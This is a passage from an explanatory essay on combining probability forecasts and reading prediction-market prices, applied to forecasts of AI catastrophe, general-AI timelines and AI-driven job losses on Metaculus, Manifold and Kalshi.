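The median was more accurate than the mean before extremising but less accurate after it. With extremising, the less expert group also beat the more expert one. The less expert forecasters were presumably more cautious because they knew how much they were missing, and extremising corrected for this. However, the researchers chose each extremising factor after they knew the answers, so the gains look larger than a forecaster could have expected at the time.

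*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar approach on forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score. Even without extremising, the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

Metaculus data support the same conclusion. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Without the recency weights, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight therefore helped more than choosing the best of the three rules.

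Extremising by a factor of about 1.55 improved the geometric mean's score to 0.111, but this factor was also chosen in hindsight. Metaculus users were underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited their old forecasts could make new ones worse. Baron and colleagues also found groups whose forecasts were already too extreme, so the best factor for them was below 1.

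*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season of a tournament and their accuracy in the next. The correlation between past accuracy and the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.13, because luck strongly affects the result on any one question. Weighting forecasts by forecasters' track records should therefore improve results over many questions, but it gives little assurance about any particular forecast.

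Calibrating and weighting individual forecasters improved accuracy only slightly on Metaculus. The site used to do this with a statistical model, which produced the "Metaculus Prediction". For questions resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *exploring metaculus community predictions* reports a slightly larger difference over the whole lifetime of questions, 0.122 against 0.127. Metaculus deprecated the weighted version in November 2024.

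None of this evidence comes from forecasts of very small probabilities. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and IARPA chose questions whose answers were reasonably uncertain. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on rarer events, mortgage defaults and defective used cars, but these still had base rates of 8.5% and 12.3%, and the forecasts came from statistical models. Baron and colleagues' factor of 3.08 would reduce the example's mean of 4.7% to about 0.01%, which matches the lowest individual forecast. The factor's success on questions about elections and resignations is not evidence that a forecast of catastrophe should be changed this much.

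For now, the median is a sensible default for combining forecasts of rare AI risks, mainly because it requires the fewest assumptions. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should also look at the mean. The mean gives more weight to the most worried forecasters, which matters if there is a real chance that they are right.

### When the median stands still

A panel's median can stay the same while many of its members change their minds. If the two most worried people in the example raised their forecasts from 3% and 20% to 30% and 60%, the median would still be 0.5%, but the mean would rise from 4.7% to 18.1%. A reader who saw only the median would not know that two-fifths of the panel had become much more worried.

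The Community Prediction can also change when nobody changes their forecast. Metaculus gives an example with three forecasters, leaving out the recency weights for simplicity. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, it falls to 50%. A chart of the Community Prediction would appear to show the crowd becoming steadily less confident.

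Publishing the spread of answers makes both problems easier to notice. Murphy and colleagues report the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles of experts' forecasts alongside the median, so readers can see disagreement that the median alone would hide. For example, the top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for more than half of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

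These percentiles show how much the experts disagree with each other, not how unsure each expert is. Murphy and colleagues therefore also publish pooled distributions, which combine the ranges that individual experts gave. Across LEAP's first three rounds, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%, so a chart of only the experts' best guesses would leave out about half of the variation.

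For a yes-or-no question about catastrophe, each person's probability already reflects their uncertainty, so the main thing to report alongside the combined number is the spread between people. "0.5%, with answers from 0.01% to 20%" is much more informative than "0.5%". To show whether opinion has changed over time, researchers also have to compare answers from the same people, as FRI did when it repeated its question about the Technological Richter Scale.

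## How a market price becomes a probability, and what distorts it

A prediction market combines people's forecasts through trading, whereas researchers running a survey have to choose how to combine the answers. Traders buy if they think an event is more likely than its price implies and bet against it if they think it is less likely, and the price settles where the two sides balance. That price can match the traders' average belief, but for unlikely or distant events it may be far above or below that average.

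### One contract

A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so a pair is worth $1. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives the example of a Yes contract at 40 cents, which someone can buy because someone else will pay 60 cents for No. The exchange holds the dollar and later pays it to whoever was right.

Buyers rarely arrive in matching pairs, so the exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes one from May 2025 for a contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A trader could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. The No offer came from someone willing to pay 28 cents for Yes, so the highest bid for Yes was 4 cents below the lowest asking price. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was available at 32 cents, and any more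 cost at least 33 cents.

The market's probability at that moment was 28%, 30% or 32%, depending on the convention. Kalshi displayed the last trade, which was at 28 cents, while Polymarket uses the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. A 4-cent gap matters little at these prices, but it would be twice the probability of a 2% event. Prices in the Kalshi data also moved in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a market could not show a probability below 1%. Superforecasters in the XPT gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance.

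### When the price equals the average belief

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), Wolfers and Zitzewitz set out conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief. Wealth must be unrelated to belief, the event must not affect traders' wealth except through their bets, and traders must have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. At a price of p, a trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q then buys this many contracts:

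x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative number means a bet against the event. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. If three equally rich traders believe 2%, 5% and 20%, the price is 9 cents. If the trader who believes 20% has ten times as much money as each of the others, the price is about 17 cents. Weighting by wealth could improve accuracy if good forecasters become rich by trading, but traders also bring money they made elsewhere.

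The economist Charles Manski showed that if equally rich traders stake everything they have, a market price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 10 cents, for example, a dollar buys ten Yes contracts but only about 1.1 No contracts, so the market balances when 10% of traders buy Yes and 90% buy No. The average belief is about 1% if the Yes buyers think the chance is barely above 10% and the No buyers think it is zero. It is about 19% if the Yes buyers are certain the event will happen and the No buyers think the chance is just under 10%.

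Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that more cautious traders produce much smaller errors. When traders' beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, their models usually gave a price within about one point of the average belief. The errors grew when beliefs were further apart and when the price was close to zero or one. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet both conditions, since most are very low and a few are very high.

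### Markets with few traders

An order book is of little use when there is nobody to trade with. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a solution, an automated market maker that always offers a price. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* gives the formula for the logarithmic version, in which Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No contracts that the program has sold:

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

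A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases C. The price of Yes is

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Suppose that b is 100 and the program has sold nothing, so the price is 50 cents. If a trader buys 50 Yes contracts, C rises from 69.31 to 97.41. She pays $28.09 (after rounding), and the price rises to 62 cents. She makes $21.91 if the event happens and loses the $28.09 if it doesn't.

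The operator chooses b. The same purchase would raise the price to only 52.5 cents if b were 500, but to above 99 cents if b were 10. A higher b exposes the operator to larger losses, which are in effect what it pays for the forecast. *Prediction Markets · Automated Market Making* gives the maximum loss as b × ln 2, or $69.31 when b is 100.

A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ gains b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not. The second amount is negative when she has raised the price. These payoffs follow a proper scoring rule, so even a market with one trader can produce an honest forecast. The price is also cheap to distort. With b at 100, raising the price of a contract on a disaster from 5 to 10 cents costs $5.41.

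### Money tied up for years

A bet ties up money until the market settles or the trader sells. Suppose a trader is certain that AI will not cause some disaster within four years, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A No contract will pay her $1, but 85.5 cents in savings would also grow to $1 in that time (0.855 × 1.04⁴ ≈ 1). She will therefore pay no more than 85.5 cents for No, and has no reason to bet against Yes when it costs less than 14.5 cents. A few people who buy Yes for fun, or hope to resell it, can keep its price as high as 14.5 cents even if everyone thinks the event is impossible.

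With an interest rate of r and a wait of T years, the limit is

1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

At a 4% annual interest rate, the limit is 3.8 cents for one year, 14.5 for four and 32.4 for ten. Selling early does not avoid the problem, because the buyer will want a discount for the remaining time. The limit also falls as the deadline approaches, so the price of a contract on a disaster can decline for years even if no one becomes less worried.

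The same problem keeps out traders who are less certain. In Page and Clemen's model, from *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), a trader who believes the chance is q buys Yes at price p only if q > pD, and buys No only if q < 1 − (1 − p)D. D is the factor by which her money would grow elsewhere, here 1.04⁴, or 1.17. At a price of 20 cents, she buys Yes if she believes the chance is above 23.4% and No if she believes it is below 6.4%. Someone who puts it at 10% thinks the price is twice what it should be but still stays out. Betting against a cheap contract ties up far more money than buying it, so the wait for payout tends to push prices up for unlikely events and down for likely ones.

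Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on holdings. In October 2024, Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced a rate of 4.05% on both cash and open positions. By December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4%, but only in markets it selects. In March 2026, it listed 13 such markets, which covered elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None were about AI.

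If holdings earn 3.5% interest and savings earn 4%, the limit for a four-year contract falls from 14.5 cents to about 1.9 cents. Interest on holdings helps less when traders would otherwise have bought stocks, which they might expect to return much more than 4%.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested how a long wait for payout affects prices, using AI models trading in 400 simulated markets on events with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years increased the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas theory predicted about 6. Paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of this increase and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. The result is encouraging, but each trader had good private evidence about the odds, which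 nobody has for an AI catastrophe. Maresca also left out the most cautious traders because they had rarely traded in trial runs.

### Contracts that cannot pay

A Yes contract on human extinction never pays anyone, because no one would be left to collect. It is therefore a worthless investment, with or without interest, even for someone who is sure that humanity will die out. She might buy it to resell at a higher price, but then she is betting on other traders' opinions.

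After a smaller catastrophe, the exchange might survive, but money could be worth much less. A buyer might think such an event is 10% likely and expect a dollar to be worth a quarter of its present value afterward. She would then pay at most 2.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, even if she did not have to wait for the payout. The price can therefore fall well below the probability that people assign to the event.

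The two distortions pull in opposite directions. Waiting deters people from betting against an unlikely disaster, which lets its price rise, while the collection problem deters people from betting on it. Suppose every trader believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening within four years, cares only about expected value and could earn 4% elsewhere. At the following prices, none of them would want to trade:

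| Event | No interest on holdings | 3.5% interest on holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Event that leaves the value of money unchanged | 8.5 to 23.1 cents | 9.8 to 11.7 cents |
| Catastrophe that leaves a dollar worth 25 cents | 2.1 to 23.1 cents | 2.5 to 11.7 cents |
| Human extinction | 0 to 23.1 cents | 0 to 11.7 cents |

Without interest, prices of 3 cents and 20 cents for the catastrophe would both be consistent with a 10% belief. Interest mostly keeps the price from being too high but does little to keep it from being too low. So on an exchange that pays interest, a low price is weak evidence that traders consider the catastrophe unlikely. Contracts on unemployment or a company's revenue don't have this problem.

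### Long shots

Gamblers have long tended to overpay for longshots, which economists call favourite–longshot bias. Page and Clemen found this bias in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and political events at that price only 10.9%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before the deadline, as their model predicted. However, prices very close to zero or $1 were fairly accurate, which the model could not explain.

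Waiting cannot fully explain the bias, because it also appears in the last days of a market. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts during the ten days before they closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. Even a two-point error can cause a large loss, since buying 5-cent contracts that win 3% of the time loses 40% on average. The researchers reproduced the pattern by assuming modest disagreement between traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, likewise found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settled as No.

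The size of the bias depends on the subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate how to correct a price. If we ignore a term for any general lean towards Yes or No, the correction raises the odds to a power s, as extremising does. The power is above 1 if prices are too close to 50% and below 1 if they are too extreme. For Kalshi contracts with more than a month to run, s was 1.73 for politics, 1.36 for cryptocurrencies and 0.96 for entertainment. With these values, a price of 10 cents would mean a probability of about 2% in politics but 11% in entertainment.

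Le's study had no category for AI, so it is unclear which correction would suit a market on AI disruption. It also excluded prices below 5 cents, where many forecasts of catastrophe would fall. Even within one subject, the bias can change as a market nears its close. Le found that weather prices were too extreme in the last two days but too close to 50% a month or more ahead, and *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling different time horizons can hide this.

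### Thin trading

A market may also attract very little money. The median Kalshi contract that Bürgi and colleagues studied attracted $8,982 in total, even after they excluded contracts below $1,000. Asterisk reports that Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, the price in one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last full week of December 2021, which they did. A single miss proves little, but with so little money in a market, the price can easily fail to reflect a risk that a few specialists have noticed.

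More money does not reliably remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts as well as in the least traded. Le found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets took place at less accurate prices than small ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the biggest bettors knew the most.

### Disputed settlement

Traders bet on how the exchange will rule, which is not always the same as what happens. Suppose that an event has a 1% chance of happening, that the exchange would recognise it 90% of the time, and that it would wrongly declare it 2% of the time. The chance of a Yes ruling is

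0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

About two-thirds of this comes from possible settlement mistakes. The same error rates would lower a 50% forecast only to 46%, so unreliable settlement matters most for rare events.

A Kalshi employee decides how each market resolves, while Polymarket leaves the decision to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners, so each has a reason to support whatever they expect the others to choose. The blogger Scott Alexander describes one case in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), in which traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a Yes ruling although there was no final agreement. A Polymarket employee objected two minutes before voting closed, then saw that it was too late and changed sides. The vote ended 99% in favour of Yes.

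Alexander considers that case a real failure and most of the others honest disputes about unclear rules. For example, Polymarket ruled that the US capture of Venezuela's president was not an invasion, because the market's rules required an attempt to control territory. He also points out that the two exchanges settle thousands of markets a month. That is a good defence of markets in general, but "caused by AI" is at least as vague as "invasion", so markets that use the phrase could face similar disputes.

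### Hedging, play money and insiders

Some traders buy contracts as insurance. Suppose a worker gives mass unemployment a 5% chance, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if she lost her job. She would pay up to 9.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if mass unemployment occurs. If many people bought such insurance and few wanted to sell it, the price would overstate the risk. This is the opposite of the collection problem, in which money might be worth less to everyone after a collapse.

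Play money removes the reason to hedge, because winnings can't cover real financial losses, and it weakens the reason to correct a wrong price. Users still have a reason to avoid long-term questions, since a balance put into a question about 2100 can't be used on next month's questions. But a large balance is more likely to come from successful forecasts than from outside wealth, so weighting opinions by money makes more sense than it does in a real-money market.

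Insiders can make prices more accurate at other traders' expense. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet raised the eventual winner's price on Polymarket from 4 to 73 cents. Astral Codex Ten reports that the bettor may have found a draft of the announcement on the prize's website. Asterisk mentions that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. People inside AI companies may know when a model will be released or how well it performs, so prices on those questions could reflect a lot of inside information, but nobody has such information about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

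Insiders can also influence how a question is settled. Polymarket's rules for one question about the war in Ukraine relied on a research institute's maps. Hours before the deadline, the maps briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and Polymarket settled the question as Yes. The institute called the change unauthorised and dismissed an employee.

### Has the growth of markets improved public knowledge?

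Markets have a good record on elections. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls across five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final vote 74% of the time. But polls measure how people would vote on the day they are asked, so this comparison does not show that markets are better than good forecasters.

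In 2007, the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could greatly improve public and private decisions. Trading has since grown to billions of dollars a month, but little of the recent growth has been on useful questions. According to Asterisk, monthly trading on those questions peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026, while trading in the median market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. These markets became more accurate until early 2025, then stopped improving.

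Asterisk's analysis finds prediction markets useful for tracking wars and other fast-moving risks. In June 2025, markets gave a 58% chance of American strikes on Iran that week, while many experts dismissed the idea. But 85% of trading on questions that help people interpret the news concerned US interest rates, which financial markets already forecast. A few dozen AI markets had attracted $25 million, but according to the analysis, their quality was too low to help anyone make a decision. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI, for instance, depends on a website where users vote for the answers they prefer.

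Alexander has more confidence in the prices, but he also doubts that they have changed society much. He suggests that newspapers seldom cite them, that few decisions depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%, and that the exchanges may not be asking the right questions. His own list includes whether the AI bubble will burst and whether AI will be misaligned. Many questions on the list are hard to settle or have distant deadlines, and the exchanges can make plenty of money from sports without solving either problem.

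## What markets and Metaculus say about AI disruption

Real-money traders bet millions of dollars a month on AI, but hardly any of it on disasters. Forecasts of AI catastrophe come mostly from Manifold's play-money markets and from Metaculus, and many of them rest on a few dozen people or fewer. These are the most recent figures:

| Question | Real money (Kalshi) | Manifold | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
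| AI disaster costing about $1 billion or 100 lives | None found | 71% by the end of 2030 (October 2025) | 80% by the end of 2031 (October 2025) |
| Human extinction | None found | 5% and 13% before 2030, in two markets (2025) | 1% within five years of general AI (mid-2026) |
| General AI | 44% that OpenAI announces it before 2030 (April 2026) | Even odds by 2036 (late 2025) | Median of November 2030 (mid-2026) |
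| Jobs in the United States | 47% that unemployment passes 9% before 2030 (mid-2026) | None found | Employment 0.9% lower in 2030 than in 2025 (December 2026) |
| Government action | None found | None found | 85% for a US law on the cybersecurity of AI models before 2030 (June 2026) |

### What people trade

Bettors wager most of the money on which company has the best AI model. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) put trading on all AI contracts at around $20 million in August 2025. Later that year, according to the technology news site The Information, people bet nearly $10 million in one week on OpenAI's latest model.

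In January 2026, three of the most heavily traded AI contracts on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists Kalshi's markets, were bets on which AI model would be best that month or on a single day. Each had attracted between $680,000 and $1.12 million. A contract on when OpenAI would achieve AGI had attracted $507,000, and one on the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI had attracted $40,000. By June 2026, 1,100 Polymarket users had traded $336,000 on the question in Struct's *Will Anthropic or OpenAI IPO first*.

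These bets settle fairly soon, and a diligent amateur can gain an edge. One day trader told the Hindustan Times that he bought contracts on Google's Gemini at about 40 cents because other people had misread a ranking site, and sold them at 87 cents. A Harvard student searches the files of Google's apps for signs of unreleased models. Similar research would reveal little about whether AI will kill a million people, and a contract on that could tie up money for years or, in the worst case, never pay out.

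Regulation also discourages such contracts. Astral Codex Ten says US regulators accept sports betting but disapprove of markets that seem insensitive, such as bets on wars. This can't be the whole explanation, because Polymarket has historically operated offshore and offers plenty of war markets. Asterisk counted 2,821 risk-monitoring markets on the two exchanges, with $3.8 billion in trading, so traders will bet on grim events. But only stories that are already big attract enough traders, which makes markets better at tracking known dangers than at detecting new ones. Traders have no daily news to react to about an AI catastrophe that has not begun.

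Even the popular AI contracts may face legal trouble. The Information reports that bets on model releases could fall under the US stock market regulator's authority if they come to resemble bets on a company's shares.

### Disasters and extinction

Manifold has many markets on AI disasters, most of them tiny. In 2025, its traders gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. In February 2026, traders in a market on rogue AI (*Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*) gave only a 3% chance that it would cause a million deaths by 2030, and 10% by 2035.

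Much of that difference probably comes from the wording. The first question counts financial damage and deliberate misuse, while the second requires deaths from AI behaviour its operators could not reasonably have predicted. The second market also had just eight traders and implied a 78% chance of such a disaster by 2100, so it is best read as the opinion of a few people who are very worried about AI.

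Prices on extinction are even less reliable. In 2025, one Manifold market gave a 13% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, and another gave 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is very likely, created the first. Because nobody could collect winnings after extinction, his market closes in 2027 and returns everyone's stake, so traders can profit only from price changes before then. It may also have attracted people who share his views. Other markets, with deadlines from 2060 to 2150, all stood at 12% or 13%, which taken literally would mean that 90 extra years added almost no risk.

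*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a post by a Manifold user, complains that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". The user instead created markets on smaller death tolls, which would leave survivors to settle the bets. These markets attracted so few traders that in 2025 the price for at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 was 56%, while the price for at least 1,000 was 55%. Those prices are inconsistent, because any event that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

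On Metaculus, forecasts of the worst outcomes became much less pessimistic between 2025 and the middle of 2026:

| Metaculus question | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Forecasters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a global catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, will an AI failure be the cause? | 40% | 25% | 468 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it kill at least 95% of humanity? | 50% | 30% | 329 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after general AI? | 7% | 1% | 168 |

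The first two figures for 2026 come from a June listing on Metaculus and the third from a slightly later Metaculus page. The fall from 40% to 25% might mean that forecasters became more worried about wars or pandemics, which would reduce AI's share of the total, rather than that they saw less danger from AI. The fall from 7% to 1% can't be explained this way, although the people forecasting may have changed.

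Metaculus forecasts for smaller disasters rose during 2025. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its forecast rose from 75% in January 2025 to 80% in October. The forecast for a version with higher thresholds, 1,000 deaths and $200 billion, rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40% the following October. Only 36 people had answered that version by the first date and 41 by the second, so a handful of new forecasters could have caused much of the increase.

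### Comparing the same disaster

The $1 billion disaster is the best event for comparing a market, a platform and a panel, because all three have forecast something similar for about 2031:

| Source | What counts | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, October 2025 | $1 billion in damage, counting each death as $10 million | End of 2030 | 71% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 80% |
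| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 40% |
| LEAP superforecasters, mid-2026 | AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 17.5% |

The Manifold figure comes from *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a market with 71 traders. Its probability rises from 54% for 2028 to 71% for 2030, or eight to nine percentage points a year. Extending that trend by one more year, to match the Metaculus deadline, would give about 80%, the same as the Metaculus forecast.

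The superforecasters' figure, a rough calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, is more than 60 points lower. Some of the gap must come from different definitions, since an accident that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count on Manifold and Metaculus but not in LEAP.

The harder Metaculus question sets both thresholds higher than LEAP's and counts only malfunctions, while LEAP also counts attacks that use AI. Almost any event that satisfied the Metaculus question would also satisfy LEAP's, so people who give the harder event a 40% chance should give LEAP's event at least 40%. On these figures, the difference in definitions can explain at most 40 points of the gap (80 minus 40), and at least 22.5 points are real disagreement (40 minus 17.5).

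A later deadline would not close the gap, because the same calculation gives superforecasters only about 35% by 2035. The small number of forecasters matters more. If we used the 25% that Metaculus users gave in December 2024, the minimum disagreement would be less than eight points.

Metaculus users and superforecasters also disagree about far worse events. In 2025, Metaculus users gave a 33% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one did. Multiplying the two gives a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale, compared with the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in the XPT. Metaculus users may not have had a settled view, however. A forecaster whose comments Samotsvety published in October 2024 cited a Metaculus figure of 5% for much the same event.

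Samotsvety's own forecast at the time was 9.7% for an AI disaster, based on six answers ranging from 1% to 40%. One member estimated a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 70% chance that it would then kill a million people, for a combined 28%. Another said their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%. Because individual forecasters were this unsure, a difference of a few percentage points between two groups means little.

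### When will general AI arrive?

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and be able to assemble a complicated model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as too strict, because robotics is behind other kinds of AI and a system that could do most remote jobs might still be unable to assemble the car. It also criticises the definition as too lax, because a system could qualify without being able to manage long projects or have new scientific ideas.

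The median forecast has changed a great deal:

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| December 2025 | May 2033 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 |

The February 2025 figure from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was about four decades earlier than the 2020 forecast. Over the next eight months, the median moved to a date more than three years later. It then barely changed until mid-2026, when it moved more than two years earlier within weeks. Metaculus' latest listing, with about 1,900 forecasters, gives a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036.

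The two recent revisions mostly cancelled out, leaving the median seven months later than in February 2025. But 17 months had passed, so the expected wait still fell from just over five years to just over four. Individual forecasters who have published several estimates also tended to choose later dates during 2025 and earlier ones during 2026, which suggests that the changes on Metaculus did not come only from new people joining.

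Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. Its criteria include answering math questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast moved from 2050 to October 2042, and then, in about a year, to January 2026. No system had met the criteria by that date, and by mid-2026 the median was September 2027.

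Superforecasters in the XPT used Metaculus's definition of general AI, so wording cannot explain why their forecasts differ from those of Metaculus users. 80,000 Hours reports that the superforecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048, while Metaculus users in mid-2026 gave the same chance by a date 20 years earlier. However, the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Metaculus's own median has moved by decades since 2020. Metaculus users also seem to be unusually interested in AI, which could make their dates too early.

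The closest real-money contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, whether or not any disruption follows, according to the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* In April 2026 its prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices partly reflect expectations about OpenAI's public relations, since the company could announce AGI early for publicity or avoid doing so for commercial reasons. A breakthrough at another company would not count.

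### Interest rates

*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would already be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. In the standard economic model, the real rate is roughly ρ + θg, where ρ is impatience (including the risk of dying), g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If θ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add eight percentage points to the real rate, far more than investors were demanding when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023. The main reply is that bond prices reflect the beliefs of the investors with the most money, few of whom may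 have thought seriously about AI, and that the few who have cannot easily move such a huge market. People who fear losing their wages to AI might also save more, which would push rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell. They should have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was more likely.

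### Jobs

Kalshi traders expect much higher unemployment than superforecasters do. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reported in mid-2026 that the traders gave a 75% chance of US unemployment passing 7% before 2030, a 60% chance of it passing 8% and a 47% chance of it passing 9%. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 10% chance of unemployment above 8.7% in 2030.

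Kalshi's contracts pay out if unemployment spikes even briefly before 2030, whereas the survey asked about its level in 2030. Unemployment can fall quickly after a spike, as it did during the pandemic, when it went from 14.7% in April 2020 to below 7% by December. The contracts also pay out whatever the cause of the spike, and Kalshi's traders put the chance of a recession in 2027 at 45%.

Still, wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. US unemployment has risen above 8% four times since 1948, or about once every 20 years. At that rate, the chance of a rise above 8% in a three-and-a-half-year period is about one in six, far below the 60% on Kalshi. Unless the prices are wrong, traders must expect either an unusually bad recession or an unusual effect from AI.

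Traders were also pessimistic about the technology industry. In March 2026, a winning bet on Kalshi that there would be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 paid 1.43 times the stake, which implies a probability of 70% (1/1.43). The contract was relatively popular, with $937,000 in trading, but the layoffs didn't have to be related to AI.

Metaculus users expect a much smaller change. On 5 December 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) gave these forecasts for the United States:

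| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, compared with 2025 | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| Total employment if AI benchmark scores stagnate | – | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| Employment of software developers, compared with 2025 | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 7.9% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Between 29 and 63 people answered most of the hub's main questions about employment and graduates. The difference between the first two rows, about 1.8 percentage points by 2030 and 2.9 by 2035, is a rough estimate of AI's effect on employment. It probably understates the effect of continued AI progress, because the first row includes the possibility of stagnation. The forecasters expect new graduates to suffer most, with their unemployment rate more than doubling between 2025 and 2035. Earlier medians on the Metaculus hub were higher for total employment in 2027 (+1%) but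 lower for 2035 (−4%).

These modest forecasts are hard to reconcile with those on another Metaculus question. Its 28 forecasters expect that five years after general AI arrives, only 39.7% of the US population covered by the official employment ratio will have jobs, down from just under 60% now. About a third of employment would disappear. Metaculus users also give general AI an even chance of arriving by November 2030. Together, the two medians imply roughly a one-in-four chance (50% × 50%) of a loss that large by the end of 2035. But the hub's forecasters gave the same chance to a loss of at least 11%.

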